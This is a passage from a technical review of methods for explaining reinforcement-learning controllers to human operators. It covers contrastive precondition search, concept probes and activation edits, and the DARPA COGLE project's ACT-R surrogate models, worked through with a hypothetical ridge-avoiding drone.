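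The search for a formula also becomes expensive quickly. Ten yes-or-no predicates allow 1,024 combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion. Hayes himself, writing with two others, later described the method as exponential in time and memory, which rules it out for most real problems. In *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021) replaced the search with an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

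$$\min_{x}\ \sum_j c_j x_j \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_j u_{ij}\, x_j \ge 1 \ \text{ for every target state } i$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if the description includes phrase $j$ and 0 otherwise, $c_j$ is the phrase's weight, such as its length, and $u_{ij}$ is 1 if the phrase is true of state $i$. The chosen phrases must together cover every target state at the lowest total weight. A further term penalises phrases that also cover states on the route the listener should take. Tabrez and colleagues report improving both computing time and the size of problem the method can handle by several orders of magnitude.

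Their purpose was to give advice. In one of their scenarios, a robot directs people out of a burning building, and they point out that a visitor may not know where Conference Room 3 is but can act on being told that the north half of the building is on fire. The broader statement is partly false, but it gets the visitor out. An explanation of a controller needs to be more accurate than that. "It turns left at ridges" is short and often right, but an operator who relied on it to plan a flight in calm air would expect the wrong route.

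### Whether the list of words is good enough

No formula can separate two states that have the same labels. If the drone turns left in one and climbs in the other, any description that uses only those labels must be wrong about one of them. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this observation into a criterion for choosing words: a concept is decision-relevant if removing it would merge states that need different actions. They measure the difference between two states by the largest gap between their action values:

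$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a \left| Q(s,a) - Q(s',a) \right|$$

Suppose two states are both labelled "ridge ahead, battery low". In the first, turning left is worth 73 points and climbing is worth 30. In the second, turning left is worth 60 and climbing is worth 65. The values differ by 13 for turning left and by 35 for climbing, so $D$ is 35. The best action also changes, from turning left to climbing. A word that separates the two states, such as "strong headwind", would be worth adding. The error $\epsilon$ of a whole word list is the largest $D$ between any two states with identical labels.

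Raman and colleagues apply this measure to controllers whose policy receives only the yes-or-no labels, a design known as a concept bottleneck. They prove that the value of such a policy falls short of the best possible policy's by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This guarantee is weak in practice, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ an error of one point allows a loss of up to 20,000 points. When the classifiers were perfect, their selection method still did better than three simpler ones on four of five tasks, including simulated insulin dosing, though it did poorly on the video game Pong.

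Their results also show that classifier errors can greatly lower a policy's score. On CartPole, in which the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, a policy with classifiers that were 85% accurate never scored above 43 on a scale of 0 to 100. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, the score reached 77. They also prove that if the errors fall in the worst places, even nearly perfect classifiers can give identical labels to the two states that differ most.

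A bottleneck removes one source of false explanations, because only the labels can influence the action. Anyone can check the claim "It turned because the headwind label was on" by switching the label off. A person can also correct a wrong label while the system is running, and in simulated tests these corrections helped most when the words were relevant to the decision. But the operator may still misunderstand the label. A team that already has a trained network would also have to train a new policy, so most explanation methods leave the existing network unchanged.

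### Why not the other route?

Operators often ask why the controller did one thing rather than another that they expected or proposed. The operator's alternative is called the foil, and an explanation that answers this kind of question is called contrastive. Some systems compare the expected consequences of the two courses of action. Sreedharan and colleagues instead look for a condition or a cost, expressed in the user's own words, that counts against the foil.

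Their method needs a model of the task that it can sample, such as a simulator, but it doesn't require a readable policy. The model takes a state and an action and returns either the next state and a cost, or a failure. The system first simulates the foil. If the foil fails, the system looks for a missing precondition, a concept that must hold for the action to work. If the foil reaches the goal at a higher cost than the plan, the system looks for the concepts that raise its cost. If the foil is at least as good as the plan, Sreedharan and colleagues note that the system could switch to it.

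The explanation comes from a local symbolic model, a description of the task that lists the preconditions, effects and costs of each action in the user's words. The model has to satisfy

$$a^{C}(C(s)) = C(T(s,a))$$

where $C(s)$ is the set of concepts that hold in state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the controller takes action $a$, and $a^C$ is the symbolic version of that action. In other words, translating the state into words and then applying the symbolic action must give the same description as taking the real action and then translating the result. The model is local because this only has to be true near the plan and the foil. The system collects suitable states by taking random walks from states along both. It never builds the whole model, since a single missing precondition is enough to explain a failure.

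The search for that precondition works by elimination:

1. List every concept that is absent in the state where the foil's action fails.
2. Sample nearby states and try the same action in each.
3. Whenever the action works, remove every listed concept that is also absent in that state, because the action evidently does not need it.
4. When the sampling budget runs out, report a concept that remains. If the list becomes empty earlier, report that the vocabulary is incomplete.

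In the ridge example, suppose the operator asks why the drone did not hold its heading and its height of 120 m. In the simulator, the drone flies into the slope if it holds both. The operator's list contains "above ridge height", "battery above half" and "tailwind", and all three are absent in the failing state. The system then samples three states in which holding heading and height works.

| Sampled state | Above ridge height | Battery above half | Tailwind | Candidates left |
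|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure: 120 m, 35% charge, headwind | no | no | no | all three |
| Success: 200 m, 70% charge, headwind | yes | yes | no | "above ridge height", "battery above half" |
| Success: 200 m, 45% charge, headwind | yes | no | no | "above ridge height" |
| Success: 120 m, 35% charge, headwind, through a gap in the ridge | no | no | no | none |

If the sampling had stopped after two successes, the system would have reported that the drone can't hold its course because it is not above ridge height. That explanation is sensible but doesn't always hold, because a drone at 120 m can fly through a gap. The third success empties the list and shows that the operator's vocabulary lacks a word needed for the explanation.

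Adding "gap ahead" would not be enough, because there was no gap in the first two successes and the search would remove that concept too. The search needs a concept that is true in all three successes and false in the failure, such as "clear ahead", meaning that the drone is above the ridge or there is a gap. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore treat an "or" combination of existing concepts as a new concept, and they prove that such combinations can express any precondition that the vocabulary can express. This makes the list of candidates longer. Twenty words and their opposites make 40 concepts, which form 780 pairs, and some of these may fit a small sample by chance.

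### How confident to be in the answer

Strict elimination is fragile when classifiers make mistakes. If a classifier misses a true precondition in 1% of the states where it holds, the chance that the precondition survives 100 successful samples is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Sreedharan and colleagues encountered this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where missed detections eliminated the true precondition and left an empty list, so the system would have asked for a new word even though the vocabulary already contained the right one.

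They therefore gave each candidate a probability. Let $q$ be the current probability that the action needs a concept, and $f$ the share of all sampled states in which the concept holds. If the action succeeds in a state where the concept is present, and the classifier is perfect, the new probability is

$$q' = \frac{q}{q + f(1-q)}$$

A success is stronger evidence when the concept is rare. Suppose that "above ridge height" holds in 40% of sampled states and starts as a candidate with a probability of 50%. The first success raises that probability to 71%, and the second raises it to 86%. If the classifier misses 1% of true cases, the flight through the gap then lowers it to about 9%. A second such flight lowers it below 1%, the level at which Sreedharan and colleagues dropped a candidate.

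The 86% was much too high, because the formula assumes that a concept the action doesn't need is no more common among successes than elsewhere. Height above the ridge is not necessary, but it helps, so it is present in many successes. Sreedharan and colleagues checked the assumption in a version of Sokoban and found differences of at most about 0.02. But pushing the box in that game depended on a single switch, so there was only one way to succeed.

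When a foil works but has a higher cost than the plan, the system estimates the lowest cost of each action among sampled states where certain concepts hold. In the game example, the plan has a total cost of 20, while attacking a skull has a cost of at least 500 when the skull is on the left. For the drone, the cost could be battery charge. The valley route might use 20% of a full charge. If, in the samples, the climb into a strong headwind uses at least 17% and the flight on from the crest at least 5%, the foil uses at least 22%. The search starts with one concept per action and adds more only if the foil's estimated minimum does not exceed the plan's cost.

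Flights with uncertain outcomes are harder to explain. Sreedharan and colleagues propose simulating the foil many times and explaining the worst, the best or the most likely run. Most of the ridge drone's flights over the crest end in a delivery, but an explanation of the worst run would describe a crash and make the route look impossible. The worst run through the valley also ends in a loss, although losses are rarer there.

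### What the Montezuma and Sokoban tests found

Sreedharan and colleagues tried the search on four foils from Montezuma's Revenge, such as walking into a skull instead of jumping over it. With ten concepts and their opposites for each screen, it identified the expected precondition every time within 500 samples. Its confidence was only about 50% for the three foils on the first screen, compared with 86% for the fourth. The preconditions on the first screen, such as "not on the rope", hold almost everywhere, so finding them in successful states was weak evidence. A system that required at least 80% confidence would have withheld three correct explanations.

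The Sokoban tests used two modified games. One had a switch that the player had to turn on before pushing the box, or that lowered the cost of pushing. The other had cells from which pushing had a cost of 10 instead of 1. The search again found the right conditions, with confidence above 99% for the cost explanations.

Two studies then compared these explanations with plainer ones by asking 20 students in each study which was more useful. When an action failed, 19 preferred an explanation that named the missing condition to one that said the action had failed in a certain state. For action costs, the main text reports that 16 preferred the explanation that used concepts to a list of exact costs, but the appendix gives 14, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. On average, students rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at 3.5 out of 5 for failures and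 3.2 for costs. Students' preference for an explanation is also weak evidence that they understood it.

Another study measured students' performance in the Sokoban game in which pushing the box with the switch off ended the attempt. After such a failure, one group saw the missing precondition, and the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen to which a trained agent is most sensitive. The highlighted area included the switch. The researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses, which came from people who had not reported looking at the explanation.

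| Explanation | Participants | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition in words | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. But the verbal explanation had an advantage because it stated the game's hidden rule, whereas the map only pointed towards the switch. The students were also learning to play the game themselves, so their times do not show whether they could have predicted what a trained agent would do.

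The experiments leave a larger gap between the explanation and the controller. The researchers produced all the foils, and the Sokoban plans, by playing the games themselves. The tests therefore show that the search can recover a game's rules, but not that it can find out why a learned policy made a choice. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are sound only if the agent acts according to the model they come from. The ridge drone's policy doesn't use a simulator in flight. "Holding this course would fail because the drone is below the ridge" is a fact about the terrain, and it would still be true if the network had turned the drone because of the wind.

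A true statement about the terrain helps an operator who is choosing a route together with the system, regardless of what happened in the network. But an operator who has to predict whether the drone will turn at the next ridge needs an explanation that is true of the policy.

### Explaining an action by what it achieves

Das and colleagues argue that preconditions and costs are too narrow a vocabulary for explaining decisions. They propose that a concept should come from human knowledge of the task, apply to many situations, and express how an action helps or hinders the goal. In chess, "king safety" would qualify, but "knight on A4" would not. By this standard, "ridge ahead" is only an observation, while "avoids a climb that would drain the battery" could be a concept.

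Their system learns to match actions with sentences. One network converts a move, represented by the states before and after it, into a vector $m$, and another converts an explanation into a vector $e$. Training minimises the average of

$$\left(\lVert m - e \rVert - y\right)^2$$

where $y$ is 0 if the explanation fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. Matching pairs therefore end up close together, and mismatched ones about one unit apart. To explain a new move, the system retrieves the sentence whose vector is nearest, for example that playing column 4 "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". Experts supplied the sentence templates, and rules written for each game labelled the training examples.

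The system retrieved the right sentence almost every time in Lunar Lander, but in Connect 4 it was wrong for about 14% of moves. It had the most trouble with moves that blocked an opponent's win and with three-in-a-rows that the opponent had already blocked. Das and colleagues also rewarded the agent during training whenever a move matched a meaningful concept, which reduced the training needed in Connect 4 by about 200,000 samples. Because the agent earned reward for acting on the concepts, they have some connection to the controller's behaviour.

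The explanation is based only on the move and the game situation, so two controllers that made the same move in the same situation for different reasons would get the same explanation.

Two user studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk tested the explanations. Participants played three scored games, watched a well-trained agent play with one type of explanation or none, and then played three more. The Connect 4 study had 75 participants in five groups. Those who saw the system's explanations improved significantly more than those who saw no explanation, only the chosen action, or numerical values for the possible actions. They improved about as much as a group whose explanations contained no retrieval errors.

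In Lunar Lander, with 105 participants in seven groups, the full explanations did not help because almost every engine firing reduced speed or tilt, so the same reasons kept recurring. Another version left out reasons that weren't urgent and grouped repeated actions, as in "for the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt". People who saw this version improved more than those who saw the full explanations or none. Explanations for an aircraft that chooses a heading every ten seconds would probably need similar editing.

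The study scored participants with the reward functions used to train the agents. In Connect 4, participants therefore earned points for some of the things the explanations taught, such as playing in the centre. The results show that people learned to play more as the explanations recommended, but the study did not test whether they could predict the agent's next move.

Analysts can also infer purposes by watching a controller, without any matched sentences. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) describes graphs that record how often a vehicle moves from one kind of situation to another. Analysts name possible goals, such as stopping at a stop sign, and the graph gives the probability that the vehicle will achieve each goal from its present situation. This probability is called an "intention" and can be used to explain why a car stopped. Montese points out that it is high both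 when the controller steers towards a goal and when the goal is simply easy to reach. A drone with a tailwind and the landing site just below it would score highly for "return home" under almost any policy. To correct for this, Montese proposes comparing the probability with the highest value the vehicle could have achieved by choosing its actions for that goal alone.

### Whether the network uses the concept

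A statement about why the network turned the drone left needs evidence from the network or from experiments on its behaviour. Many researchers begin with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from the activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes to test whether a Sokoban-playing network represented where the agent would move and which way it would push the boxes. The experimenters also trained probes on the raw picture of the board, because a probe may learn to work out the answer itself. A probe on the activations must do better than one on the raw input for its success to show much about the network. This comparison would be useless for "ridge ahead", since the height of the terrain is already one of the drone's inputs.

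Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the concept influences the action. For example, the network could have one activation, $r$, that tracks the height of the ridge and another, $v$, that tracks the wind, with the score for turning left equal to $v$. A probe could read the ridge's height from $r$ without error, but the drone would turn the same way if $r$ were always zero. The activation $r$ could be left over from an earlier stage of training, or the network could use it for some other decision.

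To find out whether the concept is used, an experimenter can change it inside the network and see whether the action changes. For a linear probe $w \cdot h + b$, the most direct edit moves the activations straight across the probe's boundary:

$$h' = h - (1+\delta)\,\frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

An edit with a small positive $\delta$ flips the probe's output. If the score for turning left is $u \cdot h$, the edit changes that score in proportion to $u \cdot w$. In the example, $w$ points along $r$ and $u$ along $v$, so $u \cdot w = 0$ and the drone still turns left.

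*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes this kind of test on a trained network. The experimenters edited the activations to change the probes' output and counted how often the agent's action changed to match. They report that adding a vector to the activations was not enough on difficult levels, where only a more precise edit had an effect. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a concept, because the edit may have been too crude.

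*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews concept activation vectors, which measure something similar without a full edit. Each vector is the direction in the activations that corresponds to a user's concept, and the test calculates how sensitive the output is to a small step in that direction. For the linear score above, this sensitivity is again proportional to $u \cdot w$. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead matches individual neurons to combinations of concepts, but showing that a matched neuron affects the action still requires an edit.

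Both edits and sensitivity scores can mislead if the concept was correlated with something else in the probe's training data. If every ridge came with a strong headwind, the probe's direction $w$ may point partly along the wind direction $v$. Editing the network's state along $w$ would then also change how it represents the wind, and the drone would stop turning even though the ridge had played no part. The training data therefore has to include ridges in calm air and headwinds over flat ground.

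An engineer can make the same separation in the simulator, without access to the network. They can fly the drone towards a ridge and over flat ground, each with and without the headwind, keeping everything else the same. If the drone turns left in both windy cases and in neither calm one, "it turned because of the ridge" is false, however accurately a probe reads the ridge. If the turn does depend on the ridge, the engineer can lower the ridge a few metres at a time until the drone flies straight on. That height is the controller's boundary, which the engineer can compare with the height at which the operator would stop saying "there's a ridge in the way".

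## The COGLE project: a cognitive model between drone and operator

An experimenter who lowers a simulated ridge until the drone flies straight on finds one boundary for one word, but an operator who assigns many missions needs explanations that cover more of the drone's behaviour. The COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation) project tried to provide them. PARC, a research company owned by Xerox, led it as part of DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ended in 2021.

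The project's most distinctive component is a computer model of human memory that sits between the network and the operator. Researchers fill the memory with records of what the controller did, written in the operator's terms, and the model imitates the controller by retrieving records of similar situations. It is a surrogate model, a simpler model that people use to explain a more complicated one. Its usefulness depends on its fidelity, or how closely it matches what the controller does and why.

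### Layers, interfaces and simulated aircraft

Gunning and Aha describe three layers in COGLE. The learning layer contains the deep networks that learn to fly the aircraft. The cognitive layer connects patterns in those networks with symbols that people can use, and the explanation layer presents the results to the user. One interface traces a finished mission on a map and divides the flight path into segments that the system can explain separately. Another lets users examine what the aircraft is good at and predict how a mission will go.

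PARC also organised the drone's knowledge of its task into levels, in structures called K-models. High levels describe actions with long-range effects, and low levels describe local actions. At the ridge, "deliver by way of the valley" would belong near the top and "turn left now" near the bottom. The levels matter because the answer to "why not straight on?" was very different for the next ten seconds than for the whole route.

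*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) connects COGLE's shared vocabulary with an earlier demand by Doshi-Velez and colleagues that designers list the human terms and give the system examples from which to learn them. PARC's plan went further by having the system and its users agree on terms and their meanings as learning and explaining alternated. This would be close to what Clark and Brennan call grounding. In the game experiments described below, however, experts or researchers fixed the terms in advance.

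In the project's early drone work, fixed-wing aircraft searched for lost hikers and dropped food, water, first-aid kits or radios. A team at Carnegie Mellon University trained its network in a three-dimensional grid, a simplified version of PARC's flight simulator, MAVSim. At each step, the drone chose one of five directions and climbed, descended or kept its height, which made 15 possible movements. The sixteenth action was to drop a package. The drone couldn't stop or turn sharply. Whether a package survived depended on the terrain below.

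The network controlled only two parts of the mission, flying to a hiker already visible on the map and dropping the package. Ordinary programs loaded the aircraft, searched for the hiker and flew home. The network did its part reasonably well, but the drone sometimes took a bizarre route or circled the hiker many times before dropping the package, and an operator would want to know why.

### How the cognitive layer makes a prediction

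The cognitive layer uses ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, meaning a program that implements a general theory of human memory, perception and decision-making. Psychologists often use ACT-R to model decisions with instance-based learning, the theory that people choose by recalling similar situations and their outcomes. COGLE's models use the same recall process, but only to reproduce what the controller would do, not to find good actions.

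Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, argue that a cognitive architecture with human limits should keep explanations within those limits. A network can respond to any number of features at once, and an explanation that lists them all leaves the user to work out which ones matter.

Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set out the calculation. Once the memory holds a set of past situations, each with its features and the action taken, the model deals with a new situation as follows:

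1. It compares the new situation with every stored one and gives stored case $j$ a matching score $M_j$, which is higher when the features are more alike.
2. It turns the scores into recall probabilities $P_j$ with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1.
3. It averages the stored decisions $d_j$, weighting each by its recall probability.

$$P_j = \frac{e^{M_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{M_k/\tau}}, \qquad u = \sum_j P_j\, d_j$$

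The temperature $\tau$ sets how much more weight the model gives to closer matches. At a very low temperature only the closest case counts, and at a very high one all cases count equally. ACT-R can also give more weight to recent and frequent memories and add random noise, to reproduce human forgetting and error.

For the ridge drone, suppose the memory holds two flights and the features are the height the drone would have to climb, divided by 100 m, and the headwind, divided by 10 m/s. Let $d$ be 1 for a left turn and 0 for flying straight.

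| Flight | Climb needed | Headwind | Action | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered flight A | 0.8 | 1.0 | left turn | 1 |
| Remembered flight B | 0.4 | 0.2 | straight on | 0 |
| Present flight | 0.6 | 0.9 | to be predicted | |

One simple matching score is the negative sum of squared differences. Flight A differs from the present flight by 0.2 in climb and 0.1 in headwind, so $M_A = -(0.04 + 0.01) = -0.05$. Flight B differs by 0.2 and 0.7, so $M_B = -(0.04 + 0.49) = -0.53$. With $\tau = 0.25$, the softmax weights are proportional to $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$ and $e^{-2.12} \approx 0.12$, which gives $P_A \approx 0.87$ and $P_B \approx 0.13$. The weighted average is then $u = 0.87 \times 1 + 0.13 \times 0 = 0.87$, so the model predicts a left turn. With more than two actions, the model calculates a separate average for each and predicts the action with the highest average.

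Using this method doesn't require accepting ACT-R as a theory of the mind. *Cognitive Models for Common Ground Modeling*, a page in DARPA's XAITK software toolkit, classes it as a nearest-neighbour method with extra terms for cognitive effects. *Masking Behaviors in Epidemiological Networks with Cognitively-plausible Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a closely related model as a kernel smoother, a standard statistical tool that estimates a value from nearby data points. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (2024) equates the averaging step with soft attention, an operation common in modern neural networks. For the same reason, a good imitation of a controller is no evidence that the controller works like human memory.

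### How much each feature influences the prediction

An operator usually wants a reason as well as a prediction. Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, obtain one by asking how much the prediction would change if a feature changed slightly. They call this the feature's salience. Mathematically it is the derivative of $u$ with respect to the feature $f$:

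$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial f} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j P_j\, d_j\left(\frac{\partial M_j}{\partial f} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial M_k}{\partial f}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the rate at which the match with case $j$ improves as $f$ increases, and the second is the average rate over all cases. A feature has a large positive influence if increasing it raises the situation's similarity to past left turns much more than its similarity to other flights.

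In the example, raising the headwind improves the match with flight A at a rate of 0.2 and worsens the match with flight B at a rate of 1.4. The formula gives an influence of about 0.71 for headwind and 0.36 for climb. A display could then show "left turn expected, mainly because of the headwind". Unlike a saliency map, this method works with features that already have names, such as "headwind".

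The influence values depend on how the features are scaled. Dividing the climb by 200 m instead of 100 m would halve its influence to 0.18 without changing the prediction. The values also shrink when the model is nearly certain. With $\tau = 0.05$, the two remembered flights give a left-turn probability above 99.9% and a headwind influence of only 0.002, although the wind still accounts for most of the difference in how well the two flights match. A value near zero can mean that the feature is irrelevant or that the situation is far from the point where the prediction would change.

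In one demonstration, Somers and colleagues showed how a near-zero influence can point to a fault. They invented a faulty package loader that always packed food and a radio, never packed water, and handled first-aid kits correctly. The model's memory contained all 16 combinations of needs. When the hiker needed only food and first aid, the model estimated 1 for food, 0 for water, 0.68 for first aid and 1 for the radio. The zero for water didn't reveal a fault, because this hiker didn't need any. But none of the needs, not even the need for water, had any influence on whether the loader packed water, which pointed to the fault.

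The demonstration on the drone was less clear. The display showed a vertical slice of the terrain in front of the aircraft, five columns wide, with a bar showing each column's influence. Columns with trees at the drone's altitude scored high, and the one safe column scored low. This surprised the researchers, who decided that the drone was avoiding danger more than seeking safety. An operator would have to make a similar inference, probably in less time.

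The action estimate in that demonstration also had a technical weakness. Somers and colleagues numbered the 15 possible actions and averaged the numbers instead of calculating a probability for each action. The result was 6.8, which they rounded to 7, a sensible move forward and to the left. But averaging can produce an action that nobody took. If half of the recalled flights passed a tree on the left and half on the right, the average could be a move straight toward the tree.

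### When an expert's word has no counterpart

The cognitive model can also test whether the operator's vocabulary suits the controller. In their 2018 experiment, Somers and colleagues trained a network on a small mission in StarCraft II, a strategy game. The player moves a soldier to either an orange beacon or a green one. The orange beacon is worth more, and reaching either ends the round. In some rounds the green beacon lies directly between the soldier and the orange one, and an expert would walk around it. The trained agent always clicked directly on orange, so the soldier ran into the green beacon and collected the smaller reward.

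This behaviour has two possible explanations. The agent might distinguish blocked from unblocked paths but not have learned how to go around, or it might not make the distinction. Anyone watching it play would see the same mistake in both cases, but an engineer trying to correct it would probably start differently depending on which explanation was right.

To tell the two apart, the researchers gave the cognitive model an expert's knowledge of the proper action for each of four kinds of scene in the game. They filled the memory while the agent played 50 two-minute games. Each record described a scene in the expert's terms and named the action the expert would take, which in a blocking scene was to go around. It also contained 256 numbers, the activity of one layer of the agent's network at that moment.

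For each new scene, the model found the stored record whose 256 numbers were closest to the network's current activity and predicted that record's action. It did not use the words. This version did no averaging because its actions were categories. If the network's activity differed between blocked and unblocked scenes, the model would tend to retrieve records of blocked scenes for new blocked scenes, and would predict "go around" only for those. If the activity did not differ, the model could retrieve a record of either kind for any scene.

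The model could also form new categories. Suppose the current scene is blocked, but the closest record describes an unblocked scene in which the expert selects orange. The model then stores a new record, "blocked, select orange", which the expert would never have written but fits the agent's behaviour.

Somers and colleagues ran the model 100 times. Each run covered ten games of roughly 25 scenes.

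| Scene | Agent's action predicted correctly | Model predicted "go around" |
|---|---|---|
| Green beacon only | 99.95% | 0.02% |
| Orange beacon only | 88.39% | 7.98% |
| Both, path clear | 49.04% | 50.80% |
| Both, path blocked | 36.04% | 63.88% |

Overall, the model predicted 70.09% of the agent's actions. This is poor accuracy, since the rule "click orange if it is there, otherwise green" would have been right every time. But the model had started with the expert's mistaken expectations, and the researchers wanted to see where those expectations failed. They failed in the scenes with two beacons, where the model often predicted "go around" when nothing was in the way. Somers and colleagues conclude that the agent has no category for "blocking".

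They checked this by mapping the layer's activity with t-SNE, which places similar lists of numbers close together in two dimensions. The map had three clusters, one for scenes with only the green beacon, one for scenes with only the orange beacon and one for scenes with both. In the third cluster, blocked and unblocked scenes overlapped completely.

The conclusion is probably right about the agent's behaviour, but the evidence about its network is weaker. The researchers wanted a layer that ignored screen positions, so they chose one that helps to select the type of action, such as a click, but not where to click. However, "blocking" is a relation between positions, so the part of the network that chooses the location could represent it. The t-SNE map used the same layer and would have missed that representation too.

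The results suggest that the layer weakly encodes whether a scene is blocked, since "go around" was 13 percentage points more common in blocked scenes than in unblocked ones. If the layer's activity held no information about blocking, the two rates should have been about equal. A direct probe for blocking, followed by an edit to see whether the click moved, would have been a stronger test.

For an operator, the useful output of this method is a warning that a word does not describe how the agent makes decisions. The display should show that the agent ignores blocked paths, since "orange selected because the path is clear" would be false even when the path is clear.

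The 2019 version of the display would have made this hard to see. It used averaging with about 20 stored examples, and in a blocked scene it correctly predicted that the agent would select orange. It also showed "blocking" as a negative influence on that choice, larger than that of the green beacon. Somers and colleagues expected users to infer from the graphs that the agent lacked the concept of blocking, but a user could just as reasonably infer that the agent had detected the obstruction and selected orange anyway.

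### Comparing a person's play with a network's

The cognitive model needs only records of situations and actions, so it can imitate either a person or a network. Mitsopoulos and colleagues used it to compare the two in a game on a 10-by-10 grid, where a player had to reach a target without being caught by the predator guarding it. The predator chased any player who came within two steps and returned to the target when it had strayed too far. A good strategy was therefore to approach, wait one turn to lure the predator out, and then slip past it.

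The researchers recorded 500 games played by a trained network and 500 played by one of the researchers, an expert player. They described every position by eight features: the angle and distance to the target, the angle and distance to the predator, and the distances to the four walls. They built a separate cognitive model from 80% of each set of records and tested it on the remaining 20%.

| | Moves predicted correctly | Games won by the player | Games won by the model |
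|---|---|---|---|
| Network | about 85% | 100% | 94% |
| Human expert | about 75% | 98% | 94% |

Mitsopoulos and colleagues put little weight on accuracy for single moves, because going left and then down leads to the same square as going down and then left. They instead compared distances to the goal over the last seven steps of successful games, and each model's distances closely followed those of the player it imitated.

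The two players differed slightly in strategy. Both used the waiting trick, but before waiting, the person tended to move directly towards the predator, while the network tended to move to a square diagonal to it. The influence scores also fitted the strategy. The angle to the target had the most influence on the network model's choice of direction on the step before the wait, but the distance to the predator mattered far more on the waiting step.

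These results come from one person and one network, so they can't show how people in general differ from networks. But the experiment shows that comparing two sets of records that use the same terms can reveal a difference that can't be seen from win rates of 98% and 100%. An observer who expected the network to approach the predator head-on would predict the outcome correctly but be wrong about the network's position just before the wait.

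*Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture* (Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea, arguing that modelling both the person and the controller in this way gives them a common ground. The two models use the same features and the same recall process, so a program can run both on the same situation and find where they differ. If a model of the operator gives the left turn at the ridge a probability of 0.2 and a model of the drone gives it 0.87, the operator probably needs an explanation. If both give it 0.9, the display can stay blank. XAITK lists this among the intended uses, along with adapting the model as the person learns the task.

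This is less common ground than people have in conversation, but the software around the drone's network would have some information about what the operator expects. That comes closer than a fixed word list to what Wray and colleagues wanted from a machine teammate. Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, have since proposed using such models to predict individual people. One requirement is that a model work with very little data about the person. This would be hard to meet for drones, because an operator may see only a few dozen missions before needing an explanation, whereas the gridworld model had 500 games from its human player.

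### Explaining the surrogate instead of the controller

The influence formula differentiates the cognitive model's average, so strictly it explains the cognitive model. Whether it also explains the controller depends on how closely the model matches the controller, and the model can make the same prediction for different reasons.

The two remembered flights at the ridge show how this happens. Suppose that the drone's network responds only to headwind. Both records are accurate, and the model's prediction of a left turn is correct. Yet the model gives the climb an influence of 0.36, because the flight with the stronger wind also happened to involve the higher climb. Now add two more accurate records:

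| Remembered flight | Climb needed | Headwind | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | straight on |
| D | 0.4 | 1.0 | left turn |

With all four flights in memory, the prediction for the present flight is still 0.87 and the influence of headwind is still 0.71, but the influence of the climb falls to exactly zero, which correctly shows the operator that the ridge did not contribute to the turn. Before the addition, the operator would have learned that it did. Checking the prediction on this flight could not have revealed the error, because both versions of the model make the same prediction. The error would show only on other flights, such as a very high climb in calm air.

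The package loader avoided this problem because its memory held every combination of needs. Storing every combination is easy with four yes-or-no features but soon becomes impractical as more are added. The gridworld memories came from ordinary play, in which a skilled player encounters some combinations often and others never.

The operator's vocabulary adds another risk, because a surrogate can attribute the drone's actions only to the features on its list. If the drone turned because of something not on the list, such as a patch of snow that caused a false altimeter reading, the surrogate would attribute the turn to whichever listed feature usually accompanied the snow. Including the network's activity in the model's memory, as in the StarCraft experiment, at least makes it possible to notice a mismatch between the vocabulary and that activity.

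Surrogates also make mistakes. The gridworld model mispredicted about 15% of the network's moves, and for those moves its influence scores would have explained an action the network did not take. Software can detect a misprediction after the move and withhold the explanation, but it cannot check a warning about the next move this way. If the errors were independent, the model would correctly predict all of the network's last seven moves only about a third of the time, although many of the differences would be harmless changes in the order of moves.

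An operator also cannot judge the controller's reliability from the surrogate's results. The network won all its games, but the surrogate imitating it lost 6% of its games. An operator who relied on the surrogate would have underestimated the network, and could overestimate another controller.

The cognitive model is still useful. It takes little work to build, requires no access to the controller's code, and yields specific possible reasons in familiar words. An explanation such as "mainly because of the headwind" remains a hypothesis about the drone until an engineer tests it on the controller itself in the simulator.

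### "What", "why" and "where" explanations

By the end of the project, COGLE's drones were delivering supplies to field units in simulated mountains, and the operator's task had become choosing which of two drones, each with its own AI pilot, was better for a given mission. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes three kinds of explanation. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

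| Question | Source of the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | a comparison of what each drone does on the mission | "Drone 1 flies around the ridge. Drone 2 flies over it into the wind." |
| Why? | the competences of each drone, found by experiment | "Drone 1 can find a route around high ground. Drone 2 can't." |
| Where? | risks highlighted on a map | a mark on the crest where Drone 2 might run short of power |

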